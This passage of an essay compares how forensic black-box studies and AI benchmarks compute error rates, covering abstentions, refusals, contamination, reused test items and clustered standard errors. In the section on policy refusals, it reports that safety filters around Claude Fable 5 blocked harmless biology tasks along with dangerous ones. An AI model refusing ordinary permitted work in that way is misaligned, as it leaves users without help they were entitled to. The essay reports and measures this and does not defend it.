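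By April 2026 the best net score had risen to 33, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, but *AA-Omniscience v1.1* still lists a best score of 54. Again, the model with the most right answers does not have the best net score. Percentages marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

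| Autumn 2026 | Right | Wrong | Not answered, or only in part | Net score | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but about a quarter of its definite answers are wrong, compared with 7 percent of Gemini's. Fable would rank first only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one. On the earlier version of the test, Fable 5.1 was 1.8 points more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5, but by the figures in Artificial Analysis (2026), it also gave wrong answers to an additional 1.8 percent of the questions, so the net score didn't change.

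The last column shows Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, which divides wrong answers by all replies that were not correct. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, not how often users see a false answer. A model that got 90 percent right, got 10 percent wrong and never abstained would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent. One that got 10 percent right, got 45 percent wrong and abstained on the rest would have a rate of 50 percent, though it would give 4.5 times as many false answers.

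This denominator now affects a widely quoted ranking, Artificial Analysis' overall index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 percent and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 percent. That partly answers Kalai and colleagues' complaint that separate hallucination tests rarely influence the main leaderboards. But with this combination, an accurate model that seldom abstains can lose points by learning more answers. If a model with 680 right answers, 220 wrong answers and 100 abstentions learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, its accuracy rises by one point, which adds 0.10 to the index. Its 220 wrong answers are now divided by 310 wrong answers and abstentions instead of 320, so its hallucination rate rises by 2.2 points, which subtracts 0.11. The model's index score falls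 by about 0.01 even though it made no new mistakes. Using the net score in the index would avoid this.

### Error rates that leave out the unanswered cases

Some AI evaluations have the same problem as forensic tests, with the same three conclusions and the same choice of denominator. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested detectors for watermarks, the hidden statistical patterns that some AI systems put into their text so that others can recognise it. One detector, an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text, returns "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain". It recognised six of 30 unaltered watermarked texts and called the other 24 uncertain.

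| "Uncertain" scored | Share of watermarked texts missed |
|---|---|
| As correct | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| Left out | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| As errors | 24 of 30 (80%) |

Tamim and Khan report the 80 percent figure. A seller of the same detector could truthfully advertise that the detector had never called a watermarked text unmarked. Both figures come from only 30 short tests of one configuration, so neither is a good guide to Google's own system. But a teacher or court that hears about a detector's low error rate should ask how often the detector gave no verdict.

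Alsayed compared systems that read job-interview answers and recommend advancing the candidate, not advancing them, or deferring the decision. The systems deferred on different answers, so each error rate is based on a different subset of the same 216 answers. The errors are disagreements with a reference produced with AI help, because the study used invented interviews and had no independent human judgement.

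| System | Recommendations | Disagreements | Share of recommendations | Share of all 216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores only | 154 | 3 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Checks and a stability test | 184 | 7 | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Classifies the evidence | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 4.2% |

The systems rank in the same order by disagreement as by coverage, so the table can't show whether the first system judges interviews better or just leaves out more of the hard ones. Alsayed therefore draws no conclusion about which system is better.

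The study also shows how a safeguard can lower an error rate while doing little good. The stability test withholds a recommendation when rewording the candidate's answer changes the result. It withheld 11 recommendations, ten of which had agreed with the reference. Without the test, the system would have disagreed with the reference in eight of 195 recommendations, or 4.1 percent. With it, the rate was 3.8 percent. The system gave up ten apparently good recommendations to remove one bad one, yet the error rate fell because it was calculated only on the remaining answers.

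Outputs that software can't read create the same problem by accident. Suppose a language model marks 1,000 exam answers, 100 of its replies are in the wrong format, and 45 of the other 900 marks are wrong. Discarding the unreadable replies gives an error rate of 5 percent. If long and confusing exam answers caused most of the failures, the model might have marked half of those 100 answers wrongly, which would make the rate 9.5 percent. Counting all the unreadable replies as right and then all as wrong, as the FDA recommends for unclear medical test results, gives limits of 4.5 and 14.5 percent.

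Other evaluators count a failed reply as one of the definite answers. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes in medical notes written by three commercial AI products. A panel of language models confirmed or rejected each suspected mistake, and a failed or unreadable reply counted as a rejection. This rule may make the products look slightly better than they are, but Fox and colleagues do state it.

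Their panel also had no way to answer "unsure", so its results depended heavily on its instructions. One model confirmed 9.3 percent of 1,295 suspected mistakes when told to reject any that it defensibly could. With a lenient instruction and no other changes, the same model confirmed 79.0 percent. The model still had to confirm or reject the doubtful cases, and the instruction determined which it did. The two percentages resemble the lower and upper bounds for a firearms study with many inconclusives.

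Ties between two AI answers raise the same question. Suppose a judge compares two models on 100 tasks, prefers the first on 12 and the second on six, and calls the other 82 ties. The first model's win rate is 67 percent if ties are dropped and 53 percent if each tie counts as half a win. The 67 percent figure is a fair summary of the 18 decided contests, but it leaves out the judge's main finding, that the two models were usually about equally good.

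### Abstentions, policy refusals and technical failures

A system abstains when it lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer, but an answer can also be missing for reasons unrelated to doubt. In a policy refusal, the developer's rules prevent an answer that the system might well have been able to give. In a technical failure, the connection drops, the output breaks off or the format is unusable. Kirichenko and colleagues did not count refusals based on policy, safety or copyright as abstentions because they wanted to test how models deal with uncertainty. The closest forensic parallel to a policy refusal is a laboratory rule that forbids firearms examiners from making exclusions based on fine marks.

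Policy refusals became a serious problem for testers in June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Separate filters screened every request for topics such as biology and cybersecurity, and blocked flagged requests from reaching the model. Testers could either record a refusal or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports how this choice affected scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The testing company Vals AI measured 93 percent accuracy with the older model filling in, which put Fable 5 in second place. With refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 56 percent and came 94th. Neither figure measures Fable 5's own accuracy, because the first includes the older model's answers and the second depends mostly on the filters.

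Its successor shows how far apart the possible scores can be. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in the SRE Bench test. The published percentages imply 60 successes, 28 of them without help.

| Score for Claude Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with help count as usual | 60 of 262 | 23% |
| Tasks with help count as failures | 28 of 262 | 11% |
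| Tasks with help left out | 28 of 67 | 42% |

Someone deciding whether to buy the service with its backup models needs the first rate, and someone who can't use the backups needs the second. The third comes closest to measuring the model's own ability, but it covers only the tasks that the filters let through, which may be easier or harder than the rest, so it shouldn't be compared with another model's score on all 262 tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, avoided this mistake by comparing models only on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without a backup model. On those tasks, Fable 5 succeeded 22.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 succeeded 23.8 percent of the time.

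Counting policy refusals as abstentions would either give a model credit for recognizing what it didn't know, when in fact a filter had blocked it, or make it look ignorant of biology. A refusal also doesn't show that the request was dangerous. The biology software company LatchBio found in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that the safeguards blocked harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones, often after the model had started its analysis. Any test requests that a system ought to refuse belong in a separate table, where refusal is scored as correct.

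How a technical failure should be scored depends on its cause. If the tester's connection drops, the failure isn't evidence about the model, so the tester should run the item again. Artificial Analysis makes up to 30 attempts, reviews any remaining failures by hand, and doesn't publish results distorted by persistent connection failures. If a model runs out of space before finishing its answer or doesn't follow the required format, the failure should count against it, because its users will have the same trouble. Such a failure still isn't a false answer, so readers worried about false accusations or wrong diagnoses will want it reported separately.

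| Why no answer came | Share of false answers | Share of items completed | What else to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Not a false answer | Lowers it | Score at a stated penalty; error at equal coverage |
| Policy refusal | Not a false answer | Lowers it, for the service as sold | Refusals by topic; rivals' scores on the same answered items |
| Technical failure caused by the system | Not a false answer | Lowers it | Number of failures; upper and lower bounds |
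| Technical failure caused by the tester | Rerun, or leave the item out | Rerun, or leave the item out | Number of items lost |

A missing answer, such as an abstention or refusal, is neither correct nor false, and including it in the denominator lowers the error rate, as in firearms studies. If testers publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and each kind of missing answer, readers can calculate whichever rate they need. Testers should also check the answers marked wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that exact-match software will mark a valid answer wrong if the answer key doesn't list that wording, and a model that abstained on the same question would have avoided the error.

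## Reused reference items and repeated test questions

The 2014 Ames Laboratory study has 2,178 answers on different-source pairs, but all the cartridge cases came from 25 pistols. Test designers reuse guns, prints and questions because new ones cost money. Reuse can distort an error rate through leakage or dependence, and people often confuse the two.

Leakage means that the test taker has seen an item before. An examiner may remember a gun's marks from an earlier comparison, and a language model may have been trained on a test question. Either can then answer correctly for reasons that won't apply to new items, so the measured accuracy is too high.

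Dependence means that answers on the same item tend to be right or wrong together. If one pistol leaves unusually confusing marks, many examiners will make errors on it, and their answers provide less evidence than the same number of answers on different pistols. This makes the usual margin of error too narrow, but it doesn't make the measured rate too high or too low on average.

### How often the same gun or print comes back

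If the questioned cartridge case in set 9 of a packet has the same odd scratch as the knowns in set 2, an examiner who notices this can work out that the set 2 gun fired it. The examiner can then exclude the set 9 gun even if the marks in set 9 would not have justified an exclusion. As described earlier, Baldwin and colleagues prevented this by never using the same pistol in more than one set of a packet.

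The same pistols recurred across packets. The rotation scheme allowed at most 125 pairings of different pistols, so examiners judged each pairing at least 17 times on average. An examiner who saw only one packet couldn't gain from the repetition. The team also collected 20,000 cartridge cases, enough to send different ones to all 284 examiners who enrolled.

Repeats were harder to avoid in the larger FBI/Ames study. Monson, Smith and Bajic (2022) explain in *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* that they used several pistols of each brand so that an examiner would not see cartridge cases from the same gun in several sets. The cartridge-case sets in one packet needed at most ten Jimenez pistols and 20 Berettas, and the team had enough of both. But the first round had 288 packets for 173 examiners, so some examiners did more than one. Two packets together needed at least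 12 Jimenez pistols, more than the study had, so these examiners must have seen cartridge cases from some of the same pistols again.

In later rounds, the team reused whole packets to test whether examiners would reach the same conclusions again and whether they would agree with one another. Staff cleaned the items, removed the examiners' marks and renumbered the sets. Each item carried a square barcode that people can't read by eye. These repeats can't have affected the published error rates, because the researchers calculated those from the first round alone.

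In the 2022 fingerprint study, examiners gave 14,224 responses to only 150 latent prints, which came from 23 people. According to To and Cuellar, the design paired each latent once with a print from the same finger and once with a print from someone else, except for one latent that a file-naming error put into two different-source pairs. Same-source pairs averaged 19 responses each, and different-source pairs averaged about 75. If an examiner received both pairs for one latent and made an identification on the first, the second would have to be an exclusion. The designers could avoid giving an examiner both pairs, since a packet held 100 pairs and the pool had 150 latents.

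The bullet study discussed above is at the other end of the scale. NIST (2025) reports that the study's 3,156 comparisons covered 1,240 distinct sets, so an average of about 2.5 people judged each set. Distinct sets can still contain bullets fired from the same gun.

None of these teams measured how much a repeated gun or print helps an examiner. Baldwin and colleagues took their precaution because of "anecdotal feedback". Researchers could measure the effect by giving randomly chosen examiners packets in which some guns recur, then comparing their accuracy with that of the other examiners. The effect on accuracy may well be small, because examiners don't learn whether their earlier answers were right. Someone who remembers a pair will tend to repeat the old answer even if it was wrong, so memory could inflate agreement between rounds more than it inflates accuracy.

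### Pistols of one model are not equally hard

Dependence matters only if items differ in difficulty, and guns clearly do. Cuellar and colleagues collected figures for each of the 27 Beretta pistols in the FBI/Ames study, all the same model. Each range in the table runs from the lowest figure for any pistol to the highest.

| Cartridge cases, by Beretta pistol | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Different-source sets that examiners excluded | 26% | 86% |
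| Same-source sets that examiners identified | 60% | 97% |
| Different-source sets that examiners rated "hard" | 1% | 43% |
| Same-source sets that examiners rated "hard" | 0% | 62% |

Chance can't explain why exclusion rates ranged from 26 to 86 percent across the Berettas. The first round had roughly 70 different-source comparisons for each pistol. If the true exclusion rate were 50 percent for every pistol, observed rates would rarely fall below 35 or above 65 percent.

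Examiners make far more errors on some pairs of guns than on others. Cuellar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mattijssen and others, in which 77 examiners judged images of marks from 22 pairs of different Glock pistols. On the easiest pairs, every definite answer was a correct exclusion, but on the hardest, 60 percent were false identifications. The researchers had chosen difficult pairs and showed only one type of mark, so pairs with such high error rates are presumably much rarer in casework.

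In the 2014 data, the share of cartridge cases with poor marks varied from one Ruger to another, but Baldwin and colleagues found no correlation between that share and examiners' errors. Other differences between pistols could still have affected the errors, such as clear marks that happen to resemble another gun's.

### What 2,178 answers from 25 guns are worth

Statisticians measure the loss of information with a quantity called the design effect. Suppose each gun supplies *m* comparisons, and let ρ be the correlation between two answers on the same gun. It is 0 if the gun makes no difference and 1 if everyone gives the same answer on a given gun. Then

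design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

and the effective sample size is the number of comparisons divided by the design effect.

The 2014 study had 2,178 comparisons from 25 guns, so *m* is about 87. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 86 × 0.05, or about 5.3, and the 2,178 answers carry as much information as about 410 independent ones. This table gives rough 95 percent margins around the measured false positive rate of 1.0 percent.

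| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,178 | ±0.4 points |
| 0.01 | 1,170 | ±0.6 points |
| 0.05 | 410 | ±1.0 points |
| 0.10 | 227 | ±1.3 points |

The calculation assigns each comparison only to the gun that supplied the knowns. Each different-source comparison involves two guns, so a full analysis would be more complicated.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption, because nobody has published a ρ for false identifications in this study. The Beretta figures suggest it is plausible. The highest and lowest of 27 values drawn from a bell curve are typically about four standard deviations apart, so their range of 60 percentage points implies a standard deviation of about 15. Subtracting the part due to chance gives a ρ of about 0.08 for exclusions. It could be higher or lower for false identifications, which are much rarer.

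Recruiting more examiners does little to increase the effective sample size. With 25 guns and a ρ of 0.05, it can never exceed 25/0.05, or 500, however many people take part. Doubling the number of examiners in the 2014 study would have raised it from 410 to about 450, while spreading the original 2,178 comparisons over 50 guns would have raised it to almost 700.

The 10-barrel test is an extreme case, with all the bullets coming from ten barrels. It has about 10,450 answers, nearly five times as many as the 2014 study has on different-source pairs, but its effective sample size is about 196 with the same assumed ρ.

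A study that Monson, Smith and Bajic list among earlier work has the opposite design. One examiner compared cartridge cases from 1,632 Glocks, which make 1,330,896 pairs, and reported no false identifications. This is strong evidence about how well that examiner could tell many Glocks apart, but almost no evidence about other examiners.

### Why one interval stops at 1.57 percent and another reaches 18

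*Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) estimates a false positive rate of 0.933 percent for cartridge cases in the FBI/Ames study, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.548 to 1.57 percent. Cuellar and colleagues argue that a valid interval has to include values of 18 percent or more.

The two groups disagree about what makes error rates vary. Chumbley and colleagues' model gives each examiner a separate error rate but treats the guns as interchangeable. They call their interval approximate because the pistol model and the number of shots between samples also seemed to affect errors. They thought differences between examiners were probably the main source of dependence.

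Cuellar and colleagues treat both the guns and the examiners as random draws from larger populations, and they want the average error rate over those populations. They also assume that different examiners' errors on a given pair of guns are independent, and that a given examiner's errors on different pairs are independent. They assume nothing about how widely guns differ.

A confidence interval contains every true rate that the data can't rule out. To show that the interval reaches 18 percent, it is enough to describe an imaginary population of guns that has that rate and would still produce a result as low as the study's at least 2.5 percent of the time. In Cuellar and colleagues' example, 9.42 percent of guns are bad, and every different-source comparison involving a bad gun ends in a false identification. Every other different-source comparison has a 0.6 percent chance of a false identification.

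The chance that a random pair includes at least one bad gun is

1 − (1 − 0.0942)² = 0.1795

and the overall false positive rate is

0.1795 + 0.8205 × 0.006 = 0.1845

or 18.45 percent. The study used 37 pistols for its cartridge cases. The probability that none of the 37 is bad is 0.9058³⁷, or about 0.0257. If none is bad, the study would find as few false positives as it did, or fewer, at least 97.5 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives 0.0251, just above the 0.025 needed. The study's result therefore can't rule out a rate of 18.45 percent. (Chumbley and colleagues give the number of Jimenez pistols as ten in one place and 11 in another. With one more gun, the figure would be 18.0 percent.)

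This resembles the earlier example of an examiner who makes no mistakes in 100 comparisons but might still have a true error rate of 3 percent. Here each gun is a trial, and finding 37 good ones doesn't rule out a population in which nearly a tenth are bad. The number of false positives hardly matters, because the same construction would still give 18.1 percent if the examiners had made none.

The 18 percent is the highest error rate the data can't rule out, and the study's best estimate is still about 0.9 percent. This limit also depends on the extreme assumption that bad guns mislead every examiner every time. The table shows how the limit changes if bad guns are still 9.42 percent of the total but mislead examiners less often.

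| False identifications when a bad gun is involved | Overall rate the study can't exclude |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% |

Even on the hardest pair in the Glock study, examiners were wrong in 60 percent of their definite answers, and they could see only one type of mark. For a gun to mislead every examiner in every comparison with another gun, its marks would have to resemble those of all the other guns, and examiners would probably call many of those comparisons inconclusive. So 18 percent seems far-fetched for real pistols, but 1.57 percent assumes that guns make no difference, which the study's own data contradict. With a ρ of 0.05 for guns, the upper limit would be roughly 2 percent, before allowing for differences between examiners.

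The FBI researchers also reply that they chose difficult guns on purpose. Chumbley and colleagues suggest that their error rates may therefore be an upper bound for casework. That is a reasonable argument about the average rate, but the sample is still only 37 guns, many of them from the same few production runs.

Medical researchers have long dealt with this structure because several radiologists often read the same scans. Their methods account for variation among both readers and cases, and the FDA offers free software for planning such studies. Cuellar and colleagues found that none of the 28 firearms studies they reviewed had calculated in advance how many guns it needed. By their calculation, a study would need at least about 140 guns to rule out a false positive rate of 5 percent, and more than 700 to rule out 1 percent.

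Monson, Smith and Bajic report that the FBI bought 55 consecutively made Berettas and that the study used 23 of them, firing each 700 times. Using all 55 and firing each fewer times would have brought the total to 69 pistols and reduced the 18 percent to about 11 percent, with the same amount of ammunition.

### Software trained and tested on the ten Hamby barrels

Researchers have built programs that compare three-dimensional scans of bullets, partly to replace examiners' subjective judgement. Training and testing these programs requires many bullets from known guns, and the 10-barrel test, often called the Hamby test after its organiser, was a convenient source.

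Hare, Hofmann and Carriquiry (2017) used the Hamby bullets for an influential program, described in *Automatic Matching of Bullet Land Impressions*. A land impression is the strip of a bullet's surface between two grooves, and each of these bullets has six. The program scores a pair of impressions by combining several measurements of how well their scratches line up. It correctly classified all 10,384 pairs from these bullets.

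The program had learned how to combine the measurements by training on bullets fired through the same ten barrels. This is the clearest case of a flaw in forensic testing carrying over directly to the evaluation of an algorithm. Holding back some of the pairs for testing would not have fixed this, because the training data would still have contained other bullets from those barrels. A program could score well by learning to distinguish these ten barrels without learning to distinguish barrels in general.

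The 10,384 pairs also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from about 200 land impressions on 35 bullets, and the factory rifled the ten barrels one after another. It would be fairer to train the program on some barrels and test it on others.

Vanderplas, Nally, Klep and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Three Similarity Scores for Bullet LEA Matching*, later ran the program on three sets of bullets that its developers had not used for training. Its scores separated all the same-source bullets from the different-source ones. But all three sets came from Ruger pistols, like the Hamby bullets, so the results don't show how well the program works on other makes.

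Cuellar and colleagues want developers to publish the code and all the data, including the training data, so that outsiders can check whether the same barrels occur in training and testing. This was not yet possible in the firearms studies they reviewed that included automated methods.

### When test questions reach the training data

Language models learn largely from text on the internet, where many benchmarks are also available. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data. This can be a worse problem than reusing guns in firearms studies, because the model may see the answer along with the question. An examiner who sees the same gun again still doesn't know whether their earlier answer was right.

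Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of new questions. If a fifth of the test has leaked and the model gets 95 percent of those questions right, its score is

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67 percent

A longer test with the same share of leaked questions would give the same 67 percent with a smaller margin of error, making readers more confident in a wrong number.

Researchers can look for contamination by building a new test that resembles the old one and comparing scores. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs. Developers had tuned image-recognition programs against their public test sets for years. On the new photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10.

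However, the programs kept nearly the same ranking on the new test. If developers had merely tuned their programs to the old photographs, the most heavily tuned ones should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) then showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the method of selecting the new photographs explained most of the ImageNet drop. Correcting for it left about 3.6 of the original 11.7 percentage points unexplained. A drop in scores from an old test to a new one therefore doesn't prove contamination by itself.

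The evidence is stronger for language models. Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a new version of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They matched the new problems to the old ones in the number of steps and in how often people solved them. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that more readily reproduced GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

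In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested memory directly by giving models the first 60 percent of a problem's wording and asking for the rest. On MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1-8B. On problems published after the Qwen model's release, its rate was zero. Other researchers had reported that this family of models improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found no such improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems, so researchers had misjudged a training method as well as a score because of contamination.

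Programming tests have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real faults in public software, and the human programmers' fixes are public too. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this test, partly because the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory.

A successor, SWE-bench Pro, includes a set of tasks from private companies' code, which models are unlikely to have seen. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 solved 23.1 percent of the public tasks and 14.9 percent of the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7 and 17.8 percent. Newer models have since scored higher. Contamination could have raised the public scores by several points or not at all, because the private code may be more difficult and the designers chose the public code partly to reduce contamination.

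Near-copies are harder to find than exact ones. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2020) found that 3.3 percent of the test photographs in CIFAR-10, and 10 percent of those in CIFAR-100, had duplicates in the training set. Many were slightly shifted or recoloured, so a search for identical files would miss them. For text, the equivalent is a translated or reworded question, or the same problem with different numbers. Whether training on such questions counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A student who has practised on similar problems has learned something useful, but a test of how a model handles unfamiliar problems should exclude them.

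### Picking the best of many versions

Scores on a public test can be misleading even if no question enters the training data. Developers run many versions of a model on the same test and keep the one with the best score, so some of its lead over the others will be luck.

Suppose 20 versions of a model would each get 70 percent on an endless supply of questions. On a 500-question test, chance typically moves each score by about 2 points in either direction. If chance affects each version separately, the best of the 20 will score about 74 percent on average, then fall back to about 70 on a fresh test. The gain is smaller in practice because versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores rise and fall together.

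*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a large-scale example at Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers is better. The site had let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. The questions came from visitors and kept changing, so the problem was selection rather than memorised answers. The site's operators replied that the effect on ratings was small.

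The photograph studies are also somewhat reassuring, because years of competition on one test set hardly changed the ranking. Selection biases the score most when the test is small, there are many versions and the differences between them are slight. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing a version on one set of questions and reporting its score on a set that wasn't used to choose it.

This problem is mostly absent from forensic studies because examiners don't train repeatedly for a particular study. The nearest equivalent would be a laboratory that gave its examiners many practice tests and published only the best results.

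### Questions that share a document

AI tests have an equivalent of the 25 pistols when many questions come from one source. Reading tests often include several questions about a single passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage may get all of them wrong. MGSM, a mathematics test, includes 250 problems translated into ten languages, so its 2,500 translated questions cover only 250 different problems.

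Miller (2024) set out the standard correction in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The ordinary standard error treats each question as independent. The clustered standard error first adds up the deviations from the average score within each passage, then combines the passages:

SE = (1/*n*) × √(sum over passages of (sum of (*s* − average))²)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *s* is the score on each, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a test has four passages with five questions each, and a model answers every question right on two passages and every question wrong on the other two. Its average is 50 percent. The deviations from that average add up to 2.5 or −2.5 within each passage, so the clustered standard error is (1/20) × √(4 × 6.25), or 25 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives 11 points. The larger figure is more sensible because the answers within each passage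 were all right or all wrong, so the model has in effect taken only four tests.

Miller found that on some widely used tests, the clustered standard error was more than three times the ordinary one. By the design-effect formula, a factor of three means the questions provide only as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions would. A two-point difference between models could then easily be due to chance.

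The correction works poorly when there are few sources. Almost half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 231 of them, come from a single project, Django, and the rest come from 11 others. With shares this unequal, a ρ of 0.05 would reduce the effective sample size to about 67. But a clustered standard error based on 12 projects, one of them much larger than the rest, would be unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that the usual formulas, which assume a large sample, often give intervals that are much too narrow for small tests. It recommends other methods for these tests, including Bayesian ones.

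Cuellar and colleagues' argument about guns applies here too. Suppose a model solved every task from 12 randomly chosen software projects. If it always failed on 26 percent of the projects in the population, a sample of 12 would still produce that result about one time in 40. Testing a thousand tasks from each project would not change the 26 percent. As with the pistols, this is only a failure rate that 12 projects can't exclude.

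Running a model several times on each question raises the same issue. A year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems. Running each one 64 times gives 1,920 answers, and averaging them removes most of the randomness in the model's replies, but there are still only 30 problems. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 59.

The right correction depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who cares only about those 30 problems doesn't need to allow for the choice of problems, and the same is true of one who cares only how well an examiner does on two particular guns. But most readers treat the score as evidence of mathematical ability. For that purpose the 30 problems are a sample, so the correction should allow for the choice of problems.

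Reusing questions also makes comparisons between models more precise. When two models answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, so it has less effect on the difference between them. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 1.3 points. The difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points if the models took separate tests, but 1.3 if they took the same test and their answers had a correlation of 0.5. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question. Forensic researchers need shared items for a similar reason, since they can't tell whether an examiner is cautious or a print is unreadable unless several people judge the same print.

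### What the remedies cost

Many remedies work on leakage or on dependence but not on both.

| Remedy | Leakage | Dependence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel or reword items | Makes repeats harder to recognise | No effect | A model may still recognise them |
| Keep questions private | Reduces it | No effect | Outsiders can't check the answer key |
| Write new questions on old documents | Reduces it, but the model may know the documents | No effect | Writing, and matching the difficulty |
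| Use more guns, documents or projects | Reduces repeats | Reduces it | Usually the most expensive |
| Report clustered errors | No effect | States the uncertainty more honestly | Testers must record each item's source |

Private tests are popular with AI testers, but they are hard to keep secret. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there. The developer may promise not to keep them, but outsiders can't easily confirm that it doesn't. Secrecy also conflicts with PCAST's condition that a study's data should be open. Errors in the answer key last longer when outsiders can't see it. A tester can ease the conflict between secrecy and open data by publishing the questions after retiring them.

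Fresh questions solve more of the problem if they are as hard as the old ones. The ImageNet dispute shows that a small change in how test items are selected can easily look like a failure of the models. Testers can compare how hard the two versions are by giving both to people, or to models trained before either existed. If these people or models also do worse on the new version, it is probably harder.

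Rotating the questions on a schedule limits how long a leak can distort scores, but scores from different dates are no longer directly comparable. For example, scores dropped after Artificial Analysis revised its factual test. Running several models on both versions shows how much of a change in scores comes from the questions. Rotation can also make each test smaller and its scores less precise. If a tester has 1,000 independent questions and releases them in five batches of 200, a model that gets 80 percent right has a standard error of 2.8 points on each batch, compared with 1.3 on the full set.

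Firearms researchers pay more for new items than question writers usually do. Baldwin and colleagues chose the Ruger partly because it cost up to 30 percent less than a comparable Glock, and called their sets "as independent as economically feasible". The FBI team considered sending out exact plastic copies of fired items so that it could more easily show many examiners the same marks, but could not make enough good ones. Copies would not have reduced dependence either. Question writers can usually reduce it more cheaply by using more passages with fewer questions on each. For 1,000 reading questions with a ρ of 0.3, ten questions on each of 100 passages give an effective sample size of about 270. Two on each of 500 passages give about 770, though this requires 400 more passages.

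## Who and what is tested, what goes missing, and whether the subject knows

Testing more guns or reading passages makes an error rate more precise, but it may still be the wrong rate for the cases a court or user cares about. The examiners and items in a study may differ from those in ordinary work, and some answers may be missing. People may also behave differently when they know it is a test.

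### Volunteers and new guns

Every forensic black-box study so far has relied on volunteers, according to the statisticians Kori Khan and Alicia Carriquiry in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*. Researchers usually recruit them through professional associations' email lists because no complete list of examiners exists. American judges decide who may testify as an expert, and two days of formal training can be enough to qualify.

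*Testing the Accuracy and Reliability of Palmar Friction Ridge Comparisons* (Eldridge, De Donno and Champod, 2021) shows how much the choice of participants can change a study's results. Examiners employed outside the United States were 18 percent of the 226 active participants but made half of the false positives, about 4.5 times as many per person as the others. Without them, the average number of false positives per examiner would have been 39 percent lower. The FBI/Ames firearms study accepted only examiners in the United States, because mailing bullets abroad was difficult.

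Khan and Carriquiry also checked whether the FBI/Ames entry rules fitted the people who testify, using the CVs of 60 firearms experts from a legal database. About 63 percent belonged to the examiners' professional association and 65 percent worked for a public employer, but only 38 percent met both conditions, so a study that required both would have excluded most of them.

However, the FBI researchers' papers are inconsistent about the eligibility rules. Their planning paper lists both conditions, along with employment in an accredited laboratory. Monson and colleagues write that participants did not have to be members, and 18 of the 157 who answered the question said their laboratory was not accredited. The study was therefore probably less selective than the 38 percent suggests.

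Monson and colleagues reply that nobody has shown volunteers to be better than other examiners, and they assume that any biases cancel out. One of the 18 participants from unaccredited laboratories made a false identification of a bullet (5.6 percent), as did nine of the other 155 (5.8 percent). The similar rates are mildly reassuring, but with only 18 people, the true share for unaccredited laboratories could be as high as 27 percent. The comparison also can't show how examiners who didn't volunteer would perform.

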